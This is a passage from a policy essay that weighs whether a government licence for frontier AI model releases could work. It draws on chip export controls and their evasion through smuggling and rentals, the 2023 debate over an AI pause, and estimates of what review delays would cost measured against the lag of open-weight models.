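Unlike Uber, none of these companies launched first in the hope of changing the law later. They had a lot to lose, since the EU can fine a company a percentage of its worldwide revenue and they all wanted to sell there for decades.

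Territorial restrictions are harder to enforce on open-weight models. Meta's licences for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) refused rights to people and companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. But nothing in the files checks where a user lives, so in practice the clause restrains few users other than companies with lawyers. It also let Europeans use products built elsewhere with the models.

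### How well have the chip controls held?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so were legal to sell in China. The department banned those too in 2023 (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Since December 2025 it has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.

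Redesigning the chip was legal, but there has also been a great deal of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the smuggling in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, the group estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, in a range that began at 10,000.

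These totals come from models built on known cases, so they depend on guesses about how many smugglers get caught. Trade records offer a separate check. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but rarely by a factor of six.

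Chinese companies can also rent the chips without importing them. This is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

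The controls leaked because they apply at the moment of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that they depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip afterwards, detect diversion through other countries, and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The rules provide no way to do any of this. Investigators usually reconstruct what happened from shipping and payment records. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over the mobile network, reports that on 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

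### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

China still has far fewer chips than the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of China's total, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from adding up supplies (including rented foreign capacity) and 2.8 million from adding up workloads. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce about 6.9 million B300 chips, which are much newer and faster than the H100. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

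Chinese models are much closer to American ones than those numbers suggest. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave 55 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 58 to the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Other American flagships scored 53.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from this kind of evidence that chip controls give no lasting advantage, because scarcity pushes engineers to use chips better. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on H800s. But Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a badly drawn threshold. It is also unknown how good Kimi would be if Moonshot could buy any chips it wanted. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents suggesting that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot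 disputes the documents.

The controls seem to have reduced the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model. For a frontier AI licence, the quality of the best model matters most.

### What helps a licence and what undermines it

Among older technologies, rules held best when an authority had few providers to watch and could enforce the rules against them. American frontier developers fit that description. There are only a handful, they train in enormous data centres, and their customers, staff and investors are largely American, so even a rich developer would struggle to hide. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back when the government told or asked them to. Heninger adds in his AI Impacts essay on muddling along that only one or a few companies in the world can do cutting-edge work at several stages of AI's supply chain.

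Large-scale evasion is easier to detect, but only if someone is checking. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of AI servers, even though the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Open weights are the largest gap in a licence. A developer that publishes a model cannot recall it, and copying it is free, but running it costs money. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 14 of them just to load the model. Most people would therefore use an open model through a hosting company, and a government can license hosting companies in its own country. Larger firms, universities and criminals with money could run the model themselves.

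Ordinary users can also reach a foreign service as easily as Italians reached ChatGPT. And more than a billion people now use AI, so developers could rally their users against a government, as Uber did against Mayor de Blasio. It would be harder to withdraw a model that people had used at work for a year than to refuse one before release, because nobody relies on an unreleased model. Requiring a permit before release therefore avoids the fight that American cities had with Uber.

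Rivalry between states weakens a licence by making the government itself reluctant to enforce it. Any agency that refused to license a model would hear the argument Altman made to senators in 2025, that requiring prior approval threatens the American lead, and would probably be shown evidence of China's progress.

A licence for public release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. For example, Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" was unreleased when results for it appeared in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Developers gain the most from such systems in their own research, so a release licence could delay public access while the most consequential use went ahead.

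### Would a lasting halt need a world police force?

In 2023 several writers debated a stricter measure than a licence, an indefinite pause in AI progress. Matthew Barnett argued that a pause would probably require a "worldwide police state", since otherwise it would fail in the long run. Nora Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. They thought ordinary regulation could not sustain a pause because research would move to countries with looser rules, and because better algorithms would eventually let someone build a very powerful system on a personal computer.

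Heninger replied in the AI Impacts essay that people had halted other technologies without any such apparatus. He thought the police would not need to follow research everywhere, because a country can prosecute people based on where they live as well as where they work. The United States tried Sam Bankman-Fried even though he had moved his exchange to the Bahamas. Heninger also expected algorithms to improve far more slowly during a pause, since money and talented people would leave for other industries. So it might take much longer than today's trend implies before a laptop is enough.

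The disagreement was partly about time. Barnett accepted that ordinary rules that only tightened might hold AI research back for 50 years, but thought that 1,000 years would take something more drastic. Heninger doubted that even a police state would last that long. He argued that an institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, and that relying on force doesn't make an institution any better at persuasion. Barnett was willing to accept global policing if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the arguments of 2023 showed that it was.

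Smugglers have since supplied perhaps a third of China's computing power, which suggests that ordinary customs enforcement could not sustain a halt that relied on restricting chips. But export controls have still left China with far fewer chips than the United States, and enforcing them did not take a police state. Heninger's claim that an industry crushed in one place rarely reappears in another is his weakest, because AI already has a second centre in China. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would not need to start from scratch if American developers stopped. An effective halt would need at least the United States and China to agree, and each would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

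A licence only has to make the developers in one country wait for an answer, which the American government managed for a few weeks with a letter and a request. It does not have to stop research abroad or last for a century. Foreign developers still matter, because they limit how long the wait can usefully be.

### What a delay would cost

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a review holds every model back by the same number of days, the public's best model falls behind by:

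points lost = 14 × days of delay ÷ 365

The loss is therefore about 1 point for a 30-day review, 14 points for a 12-month delay, and about 27 points for a 23-month delay, which is how long 23andMe's customers waited for their carrier reports.

The index also lists past scores, so we can check the formula against real models. Suppose such a rule had always applied to closed models. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public would have had these instead:

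| Length of review | Loss by the formula | Best closed model available | Its score | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| 30 days | 1.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 14 | o3 | 147.1 | 15.4 |
| 23 months | 26.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 32.5 |

The formula works well for delays of up to a year. It understates the longest delay because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in September 2024 and raised scores sharply.

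The best open-weight model that day was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.0. With a 90-day review, Americans would still have had a better closed model. With a 12-month review, the best approved model would have scored 4 points below Kimi K2.6, which anybody could download. A delay of nearly seven months would have erased the closed models' lead, because the first one to beat 151.0 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025.

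The break-even point has probably moved closer since June. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. A 30-day review would therefore use up about a third of closed models' lead over Kimi, and the 90 days in the draft American order of May 2026 would have used up nearly all of it.

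A review longer than the lag would lose much of its safety benefit, because before it ended people could get a similarly capable model that no American official had examined. It would also push paying customers towards that model.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier are rough. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on its release in July 2026 by Raschka's index, and 133 days behind by Epoch AI's scores. The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The headline figures may therefore understate how far behind open models are in real use.

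The gap between open and closed models can also look different in months than in points. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year it takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The two measures can differ because progress comes in jumps. If a closed model leaps from 150 to 155, an open model at 151 is immediately 4 points behind, but its lag in time is counted only from the day of the leap. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind Claude Fable 5.2 but 31 points below it, more than twice its own lead over Ergo.

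The calculation wrongly assumes that the open models progress independently of the closed ones. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, so delaying American releases would probably slow Moonshot as well. This would lengthen the break-even period, though nobody has measured by how much.

The effect of a wait also depends on when it falls in a model's life. If every model waits 30 days before release, the public stays 30 days behind, because the developer can train the next model in the meantime. Delays from a permit required before training could add up. Suppose a company trains three models a year, each building on the last, and sits idle for 30 days before each one. It loses 90 days a year, and its progress falls from 14 points a year to about 10.5. A sensible company would avoid most of this delay by applying early, if the authority allowed it.

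A 30-day review might not delay a launch if it ran alongside a developer's pre-launch testing. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with outside bodies for weeks before launch, and a review that overlapped with such tests would add few days. A review with too few staff would cause long delays. Applicants for New York's BitLicense waited for years, and if the queue grew with each new model, the last applicant would be delayed much more than the first.

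Finally, index points don't measure economic value or safety. The formula leaves out the software flaws that defenders could repair during a 30-day wait and the research that a doctor or programmer could not do meanwhile. A gain of a single point might also be enough to make a model able to help build a weapon.

### Which models should need a licence?

Every licence needs a trigger, and the usual proposal is the amount of computing used in training. Regulators can estimate it before the model exists, and a company can't easily hide it, but it has become a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, used perhaps 86 times as many, yet it scored 147.4 on the capabilities index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Even GPT-5, the best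 model of August 2025, may have used only 6.6 × 10²⁵, which would have put it under the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's order required a report. Some of these figures are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for training compute to be a good guide to ability.

Lowering the threshold would catch Kimi K2.5 along with many harmless models. It would also encourage companies to build models just under the line, as Nvidia did with chips in response to the chip rule. A test of what a model can do is harder to get around, and the American framework already tests for hacking ability, but such a test has to wait until the model exists. A licence could use both, with a computing threshold that obliges a company to report its plans and an ability test that decides whether it needs approval. That would require two procedures and lead to two disputes about where to draw the line.

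### Closing the gaps, and what that costs

To cover models used only inside laboratories, the licence has to apply before internal use or to the company as a whole. Inspectors would need to see unreleased models and research plans, which are a developer's most valuable secrets and attractive to spies. A mistake by the authority would slow research as well as sales. Notification is a less burdensome version, in which a company reports a powerful internal model and may keep using it unless the authority objects.

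Open weights call for a stricter test than a hosted service, because the authority can suspend a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw weights already copied to thousands of computers. A stricter test would burden researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and would tend to leave the market to a few big firms. It also wouldn't stop developers in China from publishing weights, so if American companies stopped publishing strong open models, their users would probably switch to Chinese models such as Kimi.

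A government can partly regulate foreign models by licensing whoever offers them at home. American hosting firms such as Fireworks and Together already sell access to Chinese open-weight models. Licensing hosts would cover most business customers, because businesses want contracts and technical support and restrict their employees' use of VPNs. It would miss people who run a model themselves or use a foreign site. Catching them would require the state to monitor or filter internet use, which seems excessive for stopping the kind of user who got round Italy's ban.

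Chip export controls lack a check after sale. ChinaTalk argues that they need a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, so that cloud companies know who rents their chips. This would also help enforce a training licence, since a developer could no longer rent thousands of chips anonymously. Chips could also report their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the Chip Security Act, a bill along these lines that a House committee passed in March 2026, and location software that Nvidia built in 2025. Identity checks add cost and delay for honest customers, who are the great majority, and the burden would be heaviest for small providers. Location checks worry foreign buyers, who may suspect that the chips can do other things for the US government. Some would buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei could make enough chips.

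A deadline is the simplest answer to rivalry. If a model can go ahead whenever the authority fails to decide within 30 days, developers have little reason to move abroad or lobby for repeal, and officials cannot block a model by delaying. The best open model is about three months behind, so a 30-day wait also leaves some margin. But, as with the CAISI proposal, an overstretched agency would let some models through untested, and a developer could exploit this by submitting at the busiest time. The government could allow one extension for a model that fails a specific test, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

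Only an agreement with other countries would make longer reviews worthwhile. If Chinese developers had to pass a similar test before publishing weights, an American review could last longer than the present three-month lag without losing the market to an untested model. Each government would have to trust the other's tests or send its own inspectors. Either could cheat by keeping a stronger model for its own use, which would be hardest to detect in the laboratories where a release licence has no force.
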